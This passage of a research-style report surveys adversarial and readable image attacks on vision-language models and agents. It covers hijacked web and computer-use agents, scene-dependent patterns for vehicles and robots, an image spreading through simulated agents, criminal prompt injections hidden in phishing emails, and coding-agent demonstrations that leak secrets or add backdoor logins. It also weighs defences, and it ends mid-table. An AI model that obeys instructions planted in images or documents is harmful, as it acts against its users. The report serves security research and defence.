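Having the agent review its own work lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the reviewer saw only clean information, but raised it to 36% when the reviewer saw the false caption. The deceived reviewer let more bad actions through and sometimes rejected good ones.

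A seller can also write false claims or instructions in the product description. This worked 40% of the time on GPT-4o, more often than any of the pictures did. But an attack is easier to hide in a picture, because a moderator can read a suspicious description, while a seller can pass off a slightly grainy photograph as an accident.

Agents that operate a whole computer could do greater damage. Aichberger and colleagues forced their test agent to write programs, one of which opened a pornographic website. They note that this could get an employee fired. An attacker could instead make the agent open a page the attacker controls, containing further instructions.

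Their success rates of up to 100% on new tasks and screens depended on favourable conditions. For instance, the attacker's post had to be first in the feed, and the pattern in the wallpaper had to be clear of desktop icons. When the researchers replaced the program that labels the buttons and text on the screen, success without random sampling ranged from 40% to 98%. The attack can therefore work after some changes to the agent, but it still needs the right model. Chen and colleagues provide the closest demonstration for a commercial model, in which a readable picture and a chat message made a real agent change its own settings.

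### Wrong decisions by vehicles and robots

An attacker who wants a vehicle to crash, or to drive to a particular place, needs it to make different mistakes at different moments. An ordinary universal pattern produces the same output every time, so it can't make a vehicle turn at one junction and speed up at the next. In *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern whose effect would depend on the scene.

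Their pattern is a visible border, 6 pixels wide on a 300-by-300-pixel picture, that an attacker might stick on a camera. According to their analysis, the border moves the model's internal features for every picture into the same distant region. Different scenes still shift the features slightly in different directions within that region. The attacker searches for a border that makes each shift lead to the output chosen for that scene.

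The researchers tested this on frames from 15 driving videos and 13 robot videos. Each driving video had five kinds of scene, and each robot video had two. They gave every scene its own target, an especially dangerous action. On three open models, the output matched the target exactly for 62% of new driving frames and 72% of new robot frames.

These rates apply to single frames, while the attack described in the title needs a chain of decisions. If each decision succeeded independently, a chain of five driving decisions at 62% each would succeed only about 9% of the time, and a chain of two robot decisions at 72% each about 52% of the time. Successes in consecutive frames are probably not independent, so the true figures could be higher, but the study does not measure whole chains. However, an attacker who wants to cause an accident may need only one mistake at the right moment.

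The new frames also closely resembled the ones the researchers used to compute the border, because each scene's ten frames came from one video, with five used for computing the border and five for testing it. A real attacker would therefore need footage of almost the same views in advance. The models only produced text about recorded images and did not control a vehicle, and a border computed for one model did not work on the other two. The researchers did not print a border and film through it, so the effects of changing light and motion blur remain untested.

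### Spread from one agent to others

If agents exchange pictures, an attacker might need to reach only one of them. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5. The agents chatted in random pairs each round. One agent in each pair picked a picture from its album and sent it with a question, and the other answered and saved the picture in its own album.

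To spread, an image must make the album's search program choose it, the sender ask the attacker's harmful question, and the receiver give a harmful answer, whatever the agents have been talking about. After the researchers put such an image in one agent's album, nearly all of the million agents showed the harmful behaviour within 27 to 31 rounds.

The researchers describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemiology. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it sends a picture to an agent without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for example because newer pictures push it out of a full album. Then

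d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

The division by two is there because only half of the agents send pictures in each round. If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three quarters of the agents end up carrying the image. If β is 2γ or less, the image dies out.

The time the image needs to spread grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. By the researchers' formula, with perfect transmission and no recovery, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. The image can spread even if some chats fail to transmit it, as long as agents pass it on faster than they lose it.

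The simulation made spreading easy because every agent ran on the same model, met others at random, and shared pictures from memory. Many transmissions would fail if the agents ran on different models or exchanged only text. Later researchers have taken the threat seriously enough to develop defences, including *Cowpox* (2025), designed for systems whose operator can't modify every agent, and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026).

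A social network could in principle play the same role as the shared albums. Aichberger and colleagues point out that a posted image could make an agent like or share the post, so that other people's agents see it too. This would be a computer worm, a program that spreads without human help. They did not test such a worm.

### When the user is the attacker

The victims of a jailbreak are people other than the user, such as the target of a scam that the model helps write. The image adds to the risk only if it gets the model to produce something the user could not have obtained with a text prompt or from another source.

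The available evidence suggests that jailbreaking a model with an image seldom gives an attacker anything they couldn't get another way. In *Image Hijacks*, computed text jailbroke LLaVA nearly as often as images did. Jailbreak images rarely transfer to models whose weights the attacker lacks, and an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model to comply without an image. Aichberger and colleagues say it is unclear whether harmful text from a model poses more risk than information already on the internet.

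An adversarial image would matter more if a developer protected a closed model well against typed jailbreaks but poorly against images. Many people who lack the skill to make their own could then use the same image.

### What scale adds

A single picture can reach far more people than its maker could deceive one at a time. Suppose that *N* people come across it, a share *a* of them pass it to an assistant or agent, a share *m* of those use a model on which it works, and it succeeds with probability *s* each time. The expected number of successful attacks is

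*N* × *a* × *m* × *s*.

An attack with a low overall success rate can still produce many victims. In an invented example, ten million people see a picture, 1% of them ask an assistant about it, 5% of those use a vulnerable model, and the attack works a quarter of the time. It would then succeed 1,250 times. Aichberger and colleagues make a similar argument about agents. If agents gain hundreds of millions of users, as chatbots have, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

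That argument assumes the overall rate is above zero, which depends mostly on *m*. The patch that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 failed on a fourth, so *m* would be zero if everyone used that one. Nobody has shown that *m* is above zero for a hidden pattern that has to make current commercial models output exact commands.

Shared models can make *m* large. Many products run on the same few models, so an image that works on one model may work on every product built on it, if those products prepare pictures and instructions in a similar way. Products can also share a single part. The agents that Wu and colleagues studied were vulnerable through an open captioner, even though their main model was closed. Han and colleagues report that their watermarks can transfer strongly between document readers with the same vision encoder design.

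How much models must have in common for one image to work against all of them depends on the attacker's goal. A shared encoder can be enough to garble a document in several products, but it was not enough for the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues. A jailbreak depends on what the language model does with the encoder's output, whereas garbling a document only requires corrupting that output.

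Products that use the same model also tend to make the same errors. If ten clerks check an invoice, one may catch what the others miss, but ten copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake. However, if the developer replaces the model, the image may stop working in all of those products at once.

Scale matters most when the harm to each victim is small, as with slanted answers or unwanted recommendations. A fraudster trying to get one large invoice paid needs to succeed only once and may prefer an image made for a single target.

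### The harms compared

The table lists the harms in order of how much control they need, from least to most. "Strong" means high success on questions or pictures the researchers had not used in the attack, "moderate" means partial success or a favourable set-up, and "weak" means a simulation, a narrow test or little effect. The ratings apply to computed patterns unless an entry mentions readable text. A dash means the studies discussed here include no direct result.

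| Harm | Control needed | Evidence on open models | Evidence on commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged reading of documents | Any wrong answer | Strong: 72% and 97% of correct answers became wrong | – |
| False description of a picture | A general idea | – | Moderate: 62% on GPT-4o, 57% on Gemini 2.0 and 16% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, loosely scored |
| Slanted answers | A tone or opinion | Moderate: large but uneven effects | Weak: little effect on GPT-4o |
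| Disclosure of private information | A fact in any wording, and a way to receive it | Moderate: LLaVA wrote a working email command | Weak for hidden patterns; strong for readable text, at 90% to 99% |
| Unwanted actions by web agents | A chosen belief or action | – | Moderate: 10% to 31% on GPT-4o, highest with an open captioner |
| Dangerous decisions by vehicles or robots | A chosen output for each scene | Weak: 62% and 72% of recorded frames | – |
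| Spread between agents | Selection from memory, plus a harmful question and answer | Weak: nearly all of a million simulated agents | – |
| Fraudulent links | An exact address | Moderate: a placeholder in 22% to 31% of answers | Weak: loosely scored recommendations, but no reliable exact address |
| Redirected payments | An exact amount or account | Weak: small models and a known question | – |
| Commands on a victim's computer | An exact program or tool call | Strong: 75% to 100% on Llama 3.2, with new tasks and screens | Weak for hidden patterns; moderate for readable text, with one run on a real agent |

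## Would real attackers use one?

For most purposes, an attacker has easier options than a hidden adversarial image. Criminals already hide written instructions to AI systems in emails and web pages, but recent reports of such attacks include no confirmed case of a criminal using an image with a computed perturbation.

### The attacker's options

Someone who wants to exploit other people's assistants can compute a hidden pattern to add to an image, write readable text in an image, or hide text in a web page or email. They can also ignore the assistant and trick the victim into giving up a password or money with an ordinary phishing message.

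| | Hidden universal pattern | Readable text in a picture | Hidden text in a page or email | Ordinary phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High to make, none to copy | Low, higher to refine | Low | Low with a rented kit |
| Computing | Minutes on a data-centre chip | None, or paid AI calls to refine | None | None |
| Queries to the target | None | None, or up to 1,600 to refine | None, though testing helps | None |
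| Visible to people | Barely | Yes, in the versions that work on most models | No | Yes |
| Reliability on commercial assistants | Fair at changing what they see, very poor at exact output | Moderate, even for exact tool calls | No success rates from real attacks | Needs no assistant |
| Reuse | Across questions or pictures, rarely across models | Across questions and pictures, less across models | On any page or email | On any recipient |

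Getting a useful result from a hidden pattern is harder than finding the computing power to make one. In *VisInject*, each universal image took between 7 and 19 minutes to make on one Nvidia H200 chip, and adding it to a new photograph took seconds. If such a chip rents for $4 an hour, an image costs between $0.47 and $1.27. The researchers rate the misuse value of their images as low, because readable text and ordinary deception are cheaper and deliver the attacker's message more reliably.

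Hidden text is the easiest way to get instructions to an assistant, so an attacker needs a reason to use a picture. One reason is that developers have worked harder on resisting typed instructions. On GPT-5.5, for example, Chen and colleagues could hijack their simulated OpenClaw agent only after adding a picture with readable words to the text. This gives attackers a motive to put words in pictures, which doesn't require a hidden pattern.

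### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers choose whichever strategy achieves their goal with the least money and effort, which is seldom one that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations.

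The researchers then looked at phishing websites that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been around for decades and still worked.

Counting queries is the usual way to measure an attack's cost, but it can mislead because it leaves out the hours people spend, which may cost an attacker more. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost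 in money, and none counted human effort.

Companies also rarely rely on one model. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, and an attacker had to get past all of them. The early layers were meant to block mass attacks, including those that send many queries. The system also delayed its responses, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each attempt.

This last point applies less well to assistants, which answer every picture within seconds. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It gives three reasons they would struggle: they lack the model's weights, they can't query the detector, and they can't freely change network traffic without breaking it. Only the first holds for a commercial assistant, because anyone can query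 one and almost any small change to a picture's pixels leaves it a valid picture.

An attacker can also search for adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. This takes more attempts than using gradients, and may work less well in practice than in the laboratory. Earlier studies reported that such searches fooled image classifiers over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. However, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found them less effective against real cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests.

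Apruzzese and colleagues admitted at the end of their conference talk that they could not yet prove the claim in their paper's title. Their evidence comes from phishing and spam and predates assistants that accept images. The economic argument still holds, however, and it gives a way to compare an attacker's options today.

### Successes in 100,000 encounters

The table estimates how often an attack would succeed if assistants processed an attacker's picture 100,000 times, each time with a question from a user. It uses *VisInject*'s success rates for hidden patterns and the rates Chen and colleagues found when they moved a refined readable line to a new picture with a new question.

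| Attack and measure of success | Rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pattern, target in the attacker's own words | 0.030% | 30 |
| Hidden pattern, any trace of the target | 0.756% | 756 |
| Readable line, exact tool call on GPT-5.5 | 30% | 30,000 |
| Readable line, exact tool call on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56,000 |

The readable line does about a thousand times better than the hidden pattern on the strictest measure, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. *VisInject* attacked small open models and tested each image on the same models used to compute it, so a hidden pattern would probably do worse on a commercial assistant. The hidden pattern also only had to produce a phrase, which is easier than producing a working tool call. Both differences favour the hidden pattern, so correcting for them would widen the gap.

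Other differences favour the readable line. A person could see it, and the researchers had refined it with up to 1,600 queries to the model under attack, while *VisInject* made no queries to a deployed model. The hidden pattern also had no detectable effect on one of *VisInject*'s four models, which supplied a third of the trials. Without that model, the pattern would have about 45 verbatim successes and 1,134 of any kind. An attacker would also choose a target that works relatively well, such as the web address, for which *VisInject*'s rates imply 212 verbatim successes and 1,587 of any kind.

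The figure of 30 is very uncertain because it comes from only two successes, apparently with the same screenshot and question. Even if all the trials had been independent, two successes in 6,615 would be consistent with a rate from about 4 to 109 per 100,000. The readable rates are averages over 100 different goals, each with its own line, so a single line copied 100,000 times could succeed much more or much less often than average.

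Chen and colleagues' own tests allow a fairer comparison because they used the same models, documents and tool calls for both kinds of attack. The hidden pattern was the one developed by Ding and colleagues, and the user's question was known in advance. The table shows the success rates as successes per 100,000 encounters.

| Model | Hidden pattern | Readable line, first attempt | Readable line, refined |
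|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6,000 | 47,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4,000 | 47,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10,000 | 32,000 | 85,000 |

The readable line succeeded more often on all three models even on the first attempt, before any refinement. The margin is small on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and no successes in 100 trials could still mean a true rate of up to about 3%. The main remaining difference is that the text is visible, which matters only if someone notices it and stops the attack.

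How often they would have to stop it is easy to work out. Let *s*ₕ and *s*ᵣ be the success rates of the hidden pattern and the readable line, and let *d* be the share of readable lines that people or filters catch. If nobody ever catches the hidden pattern, it does better only when

*d* > 1 − *s*ₕ / *s*ᵣ.

Given *VisInject*'s verbatim rate and the 30% for GPT-5.5, people or filters would have to catch 99.9% of the readable lines. If any trace of the target counts as a success, the threshold drops to 97.5%. Both figures have all the problems of the first comparison. The threshold is much lower for an attacker who only needs to change what an assistant sees, because hidden patterns are far better at that.

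### Shared tools and help from AI

One skilled group could make images for many unskilled attackers. Ordinary phishing already works this way, with criminals selling ready-made tools to others. This phishing-as-a-service is increasing both the number of attacks and their success, according to Digital Terminal's *AI and Phishing as a Service Fuel Rise in Email Attacks*, which reports on a 2026 study by the email security company Barracuda. A finished adversarial image would be even easier to pass on, since it is only a file.

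If an image costs *F* to develop and *k* attackers share the cost, each pays *F*/*k*. If enough attackers share an image, the skill needed to make it is little reason to doubt that they would use one. But sharing doesn't raise the success rate, and the group would have to make a new image whenever a developer replaced the model.

Attackers can share readable text just as easily. Chen and colleagues had an AI coding agent study successful attacks and collect 32 reusable patterns. Starting from these patterns raised the success rate of unrefined attacks from 32% to 75% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate barely changed on the two more resistant models, staying at 6% on GPT-5.5 and rising from 4% to 6% on Claude Opus 4.7. A shared collection may therefore be enough against a less resistant model, but attackers still have to refine each attack against a more resistant one.

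AI systems can now do much of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and an agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. A year later, the agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. However, they attacked text models whose weights they had, and they did much worse without a library of published methods.

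*DarkLLM* (2026) uses a language model to turn a plain-language description of the attacker's goal into an image perturbation, so the attacker would not have to write a new attack for each goal. The paper reports that these perturbations transfer well between different vision models. This makes it easier to change what a model perceives, which was already the more practical kind of attack, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could dictate an assistant's exact words.

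AI also makes the alternatives easier. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and judged the readable lines in Chen and colleagues' experiments, after some other models had refused the task. An AI system that can compute an adversarial image can also write a convincing phishing email, so better AI won't necessarily make criminals switch to images unless it improves the success of hidden patterns more than that of the alternatives.

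### What criminals have done

The clearest recent example of criminal use involves hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda reported on 7 October. The email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment. It also contained hidden instructions meant to make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not say how many victims it had.

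The trick is at least plausible. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company Permiso used text in an email to alter Microsoft Copilot's summaries, a method that could insert false security alerts.

Many attackers seem more interested in getting past AI security tools than in controlling assistants. Scholten and Filar's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) reports that almost all the prompt injections the security company Sublime was seeing tried to make such tools judge a message harmless. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, has reported its first case of hidden web instructions aimed at an AI system that reviews adverts. An even simpler method is to pad an email with harmless text that filters read but people can't see. Barracuda has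 counted more than a million phishing attacks that did this, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026).

Most hidden instructions on the open web are still amateurish. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched public web pages for known patterns of hidden instructions. The search drew on a collection of two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google found mainly pranks and experiments by individual website owners, who did not use the advanced techniques in recent research. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

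None of these reports describes a criminal using a computed perturbation. That fits what Apruzzese and colleagues argue, but it doesn't prove such attacks never happen. Google searched for written patterns, which a perturbation does not contain, and left out social media, where an attacker might post a picture. A victim might also mistake the result for an ordinary AI error and never report it.

### What researchers have demonstrated

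Researchers have gone further than criminals in using images, mostly images that contain text. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a July demonstration by the ASSET Research Group. The researchers put instructions in an image file and, in a second file, told AI coding agents to trust the image. A person reviewing the code might never open the image, but an agent later working on an ordinary task could follow the instructions and copy secret information into the code.

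The result depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code, where the attack failed with every model the researchers tried. So an attacker who knows only which model a victim uses can't tell whether the attack will work.

In another demonstration, the security company DeepKeep hid almost invisible text in images stored in a public code repository. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes one test in which a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker full access. DeepKeep reported that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the vulnerable models, but Chen and colleagues found that their faintest text never worked on the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two groups used different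 tasks as well as different models, and Davison gives no success rates for DeepKeep's attack, so it is hard to say how reliable nearly invisible text is.

*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes work at Florida International University that used a computed perturbation. The altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests, including those on BLIP-2, an open model from 2023. This was a laboratory jailbreak, and it is weak evidence of whether a criminal could use such an image against someone else's assistant.

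### Where a hidden pattern could pay off

A hidden pattern is most useful to attackers when readable text would give them away and they only need the AI to get the wrong impression of the picture. Examples include a dishonest seller whose photographs go through both human and automated checks, and an advertiser trying to get a banned product past an AI reviewer. Criminals already try to mislead automated reviewers with text, so they have a motive to try pictures if text stops working.

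Knowing the target's model would help too. If a company checks documents with an unmodified open model, an attacker can use the public weights to compute a pattern and test it in private. One large fraud could then justify weeks of skilled work, even if the image were useless against anyone else.

An attacker who wants an agent to run an exact command has much less reason to use a hidden pattern. Readable text in the image works far more often against current commercial models, and an unattended agent may process it before anyone sees the image.

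## What defences exist, and how well do they work?

No defence tested so far stops every kind of attack image. Training a model's vision encoder on attacked pictures gives strong protection against hidden patterns that make the model output exact words, but it also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. It isn't designed to stop readable instructions. Simple defences against readable text make attacks on commercial models succeed less often, but don't stop them entirely.

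Most defences are meant to make the model harder to fool by changing the picture, the encoder or the way the language model handles its input. Others limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

Results also depend on whether the attacker knows about the defence. Many researchers test a defence on images computed before it was in place. An attacker who knows about the defence can account for it when computing a new image, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

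### Changing the picture before the model reads it

An operator can shrink, compress or add noise to every incoming picture. A hidden pattern relies on many small changes working together, so this processing may damage it more than the picture's main content. For example, an operator can halve a picture's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. If the attacker changed the four values in unrelated directions, the average typically changes by half as much as each value did, while a patch of plain sky looks the same. An attacker who expects the averaging can search for a pattern that survives it.

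In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) applied strong random changes to attacked pictures before giving them to an ordinary open model. The model's performance rose from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. The attacker in this test had the model's weights but did not know that anyone would alter the pictures. Jain and colleagues say such methods usually give only partial protection against attackers who adapt. For instance, Rahmatullaev and colleagues allowed for small random changes when searching for their jailbreak images, so the images still worked after being saved.

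Readable text can survive heavier image processing. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds on pictures containing their refined readable lines. Heavy JPEG compression cut the rate of exact tool calls from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 24% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 65% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Halving the resolution and scaling the picture back up cut the rates to 4%, 25% and 57%, respectively.

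Blur strong enough to hide an instruction may also hide the small print the user is asking about. Chen and colleagues reported the attack's success but not the effect on answers to ordinary questions. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured both for added noise. On the open model InternVL3.5, very heavy noise completely stopped written instructions but also reduced correct answers about clean pictures from 65.5% to 42.8%.

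Noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee, through a method called randomised smoothing. The system classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the majority answer. If there are two possible labels and the winning one has probability *p* under noise with standard deviation σ, no perturbation of total size below

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the majority. Total size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. A perturbation that changes every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 16/255 has a total size of about 24.3. Even with noise this heavy, the guarantee covers only perturbations about a twentieth of that size. Jain and colleagues add that such proofs apply most naturally to a separate encoder, and that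 extending them to everything a chat model writes remains difficult.

### Detecting attack images

A detector tries to reject adversarial pictures instead of cleaning them. In one method, feature squeezing, the operator runs the model on the picture and on a simplified copy, for example with fewer colours. The two results should agree for an ordinary picture, but they may differ for an adversarial one because simplifying the picture can disrupt a fragile pattern. This takes at least one extra run and suits classifiers better than chat models, which may word an answer differently after any small change.

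False alarms are a serious problem for detectors because attacks are probably rare. For example, if a service received ten million pictures, 100 of them attacks, and its detector caught 99% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pictures, it would catch 99 attacks and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real.

A service with a narrow purpose can be stricter about which images it accepts. Jain and colleagues describe a defence that checks whether an image fits what the application expects, then looks for malicious instructions in it. An expenses program could reject holiday photographs, for example, but an attacker could still add a hidden pattern to a real receipt. A detector that looks for written instructions will miss the pattern because the pattern contains no words. According to the survey, attackers can often get even written instructions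 past detectors based on language models by rewording the instructions or splitting them up.

### Blocking known images by fingerprint

If a platform knows about an attack image, it can store the image's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, and block any upload that matches. An exact fingerprint changes completely when any part of the file changes, so a messaging app that recompresses pictures would prevent a match even if nobody was trying to avoid the block.

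Perceptual fingerprints stay similar when a picture changes slightly, so they catch more copies than exact matching does. However, an adversarial image is itself a slightly changed ordinary picture, so a fingerprint loose enough to match recompressed copies would probably also match the harmless original. The platform would then block people who had posted that original.

Neither kind of fingerprint helps much against someone who can make new images. If a pattern is universal across carrier images, an attacker can add it to another photograph, which has a different fingerprint. An attacker can also compute a new pattern, which *VisInject* did in minutes. Readable text is even easier to move to another picture.

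Fingerprints are more useful against people who can copy an adversarial image but can't make one. They can't alter the image freely, because some changes that avoid a match would also break the attack. Blocking exact and near copies could therefore slow the spread of a widely shared image, though it wouldn't stop the person who made it.

### Training vision encoders on attacked pictures

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. The best-known version for vision-language models comes from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. They started with the finished CLIP encoder φ₀, which many open models use, and trained a new version φ to minimise

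E*ₓ* max ‖ φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*) ‖²,

where the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. At each step, the computer searches for the pattern that most disturbs the new encoder's output. It then adjusts the encoder so that the altered picture produces nearly the same vectors as the clean picture did in the original. Because those vectors stay similar, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP in the first place.

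The researchers then attacked LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder in place. They tried to make it output six exact texts, including a web address and an email command, using 25 pictures for each. All the attacks had a budget of 4/255. The table also gives average scores on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. These tests use different scales, so the averages are useful only for comparing encoders.

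| Encoder | Average score, clean pictures | Average score, attacked pictures | Exact text forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Trained with a budget of 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 2% |
| Trained with a budget of 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 0% |

Training at 4/255 stopped all 150 attempts to dictate text, although that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. It was much less effective against disturbance, as attacks still reduced the average score from 65.0 to 26.3. An attacker could still make a model misread a document even if the model no longer repeats the attacker's web address.

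The model's ability to read text in pictures declined more than most of its other abilities. Its score on questions about such text fell by about a quarter, from 37.1 with the ordinary encoder to 27.6 with the one trained at 4/255. That would matter to anyone using the model for receipts or forms.

The researchers computed the images on the defended models, so these figures already allow for an attacker who knows about the defence. They also ran long searches. Shorter ones succeeded much less often, so a weak test can make a defence look better than it is.

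The protection weakens when the attacker exceeds the budget used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method with 40 harmful requests. At an attack budget of 64/255, the model complied with 36 requests with the ordinary encoder and 23 with the encoder trained at 4/255. Without an attack, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively. They call this test preliminary and say it may overestimate the protection.

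The new encoder also protected against images computed on a different model that used ordinary CLIP. These images reduced LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5 with the ordinary encoder, but the score was 108.8 with the encoder trained at 4/255. This matters for closed products because outsiders usually compute their images on ordinary open encoders. An attacker who computed them on a robust encoder instead might do better.

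### Stronger encoders and their costs

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new version of CLIP on attacked web pictures from the start, instead of adding them at the end. On ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, it correctly labelled 74.8% of clean pictures and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The encoder from *Robust CLIP* scored 70.8% and 35.4%, and an ordinary CLIP encoder 76.6% and 0%. The new encoder was much more accurate under attack and lost little accuracy on clean pictures, but it was also larger than the others and learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gain.

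The researchers say adversarial training often takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. That adds a manageable amount when a developer briefly retrains a finished encoder, but a large amount when the developer trains one from scratch on web data.

They also trained the complete chat model on attacked pictures, which made it more robust if its encoder was already robust but made it collapse if the encoder was ordinary. Malik and colleagues similarly found that such training worsened an ordinary model's answers about both clean and attacked pictures, so developers can't easily use it to make up for a fragile encoder.

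Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the new vectors close to the old ones limited *Robust CLIP*'s protection. They removed this restriction and trained the rest of the model to work with a robust encoder. Under strong attacks, captioning scores were 28 points higher on average than with encoders that developers can simply swap in. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports a similar advantage. Under attack at 4/255, its model correctly answered 49.3% of questions on a standard test, compared with 31.9% for a model using Sim-CLIP, an earlier robust encoder. Attempts to force particular outputs failed even with larger perturbations.

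When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their most robust model, the computed patterns began to work like written text in the picture. This suggests that attackers will turn to readable text as hidden patterns become harder to use. An encoder can't ignore text, because users need the model to read it.

All these tests used open models, mostly versions of LLaVA. *VisInject* suggests that leading commercial models have probably also had some training on noisy pictures, which might explain why an attack image failed against GPT-4o. That is a guess about how OpenAI trains its models, based on a single trial.

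### Why BLIP-2's answers never changed

A model that resisted hidden patterns without special training would avoid these drawbacks. *VisInject* raises the possibility that BLIP-2 is such a model. Its answers did not change in any of the 2,205 pairs, even though the researchers used it in computing every attack image.

They propose three causes, which could have worked together:

- The network that turned each attack image into a faint pattern may have lost the part of the signal that affects BLIP-2.
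- BLIP-2 takes smaller pictures than the other models, so its software averaged every four pixels into one. A component called a Q-Former then compressed the whole picture into 32 tokens. Either step could have removed the pattern.
- The search may have neglected BLIP-2 because the model supplied weaker gradients than the others.

The paper presents the Q-Former as the established cause in one place, but later says the researchers did not run the experiment that could separate some of these explanations. They would need to give BLIP-2 the original attack image without first turning it into a faint pattern. If BLIP-2's answers then changed, the conversion would be the likely cause. If they didn't, the cause could be either the model's design or a search that neglected BLIP-2.

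A simpler possible explanation is that BLIP-2 did not use the pictures at all in this test, in which case no pattern could have changed its answers. An easy check would be to show it two unrelated clean pictures and compare the answers.

Other experiments also make it unlikely that a Q-Former protects a model from an attacker who has the weights. Bailey and colleagues made InstructBLIP, which also has a Q-Former, produce an exact sentence 80.6% of the time. So the BLIP-2 result is not a good reason to add a Q-Former as a defence.

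### Training models to treat text in pictures as data

A vision-language model has to read text in a picture without obeying it. Developers can train for this by showing the model pictures that contain instructions and rewarding it for answering the user instead. Lu, Zeng and colleagues compared this kind of training with several other defences, including their own method, ARGUS, which changes the model's activations while it runs without changing its weights.

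ARGUS relies on the finding that a model's activations reveal whose instruction it is following. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the activations *a* at one layer. It computes the score *w* · *a* + *b*, which is positive when the model is following the instruction in the picture and negative when it is following the user. As the model writes, ARGUS replaces *a* with

*a* − α*w*, where α = max( 0, ( *w* · *a* + *b* + τ ) / ‖*w*‖² ).

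This moves the score to −τ, a safe distance on the user's side, unless it is already there. ARGUS instead pushes the first token with a fixed strength. It makes these changes only if an earlier layer indicates that the picture contains an instruction. ARGUS then checks the result at a later layer and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the picture's instruction.

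The researchers tested 1,000 pictures on Qwen2-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters. The attacker instructed the model to print a random string, and an attack succeeded if the answer contained the whole string.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's question answered correctly despite the attack | Correct answers, clean pictures | Extra time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
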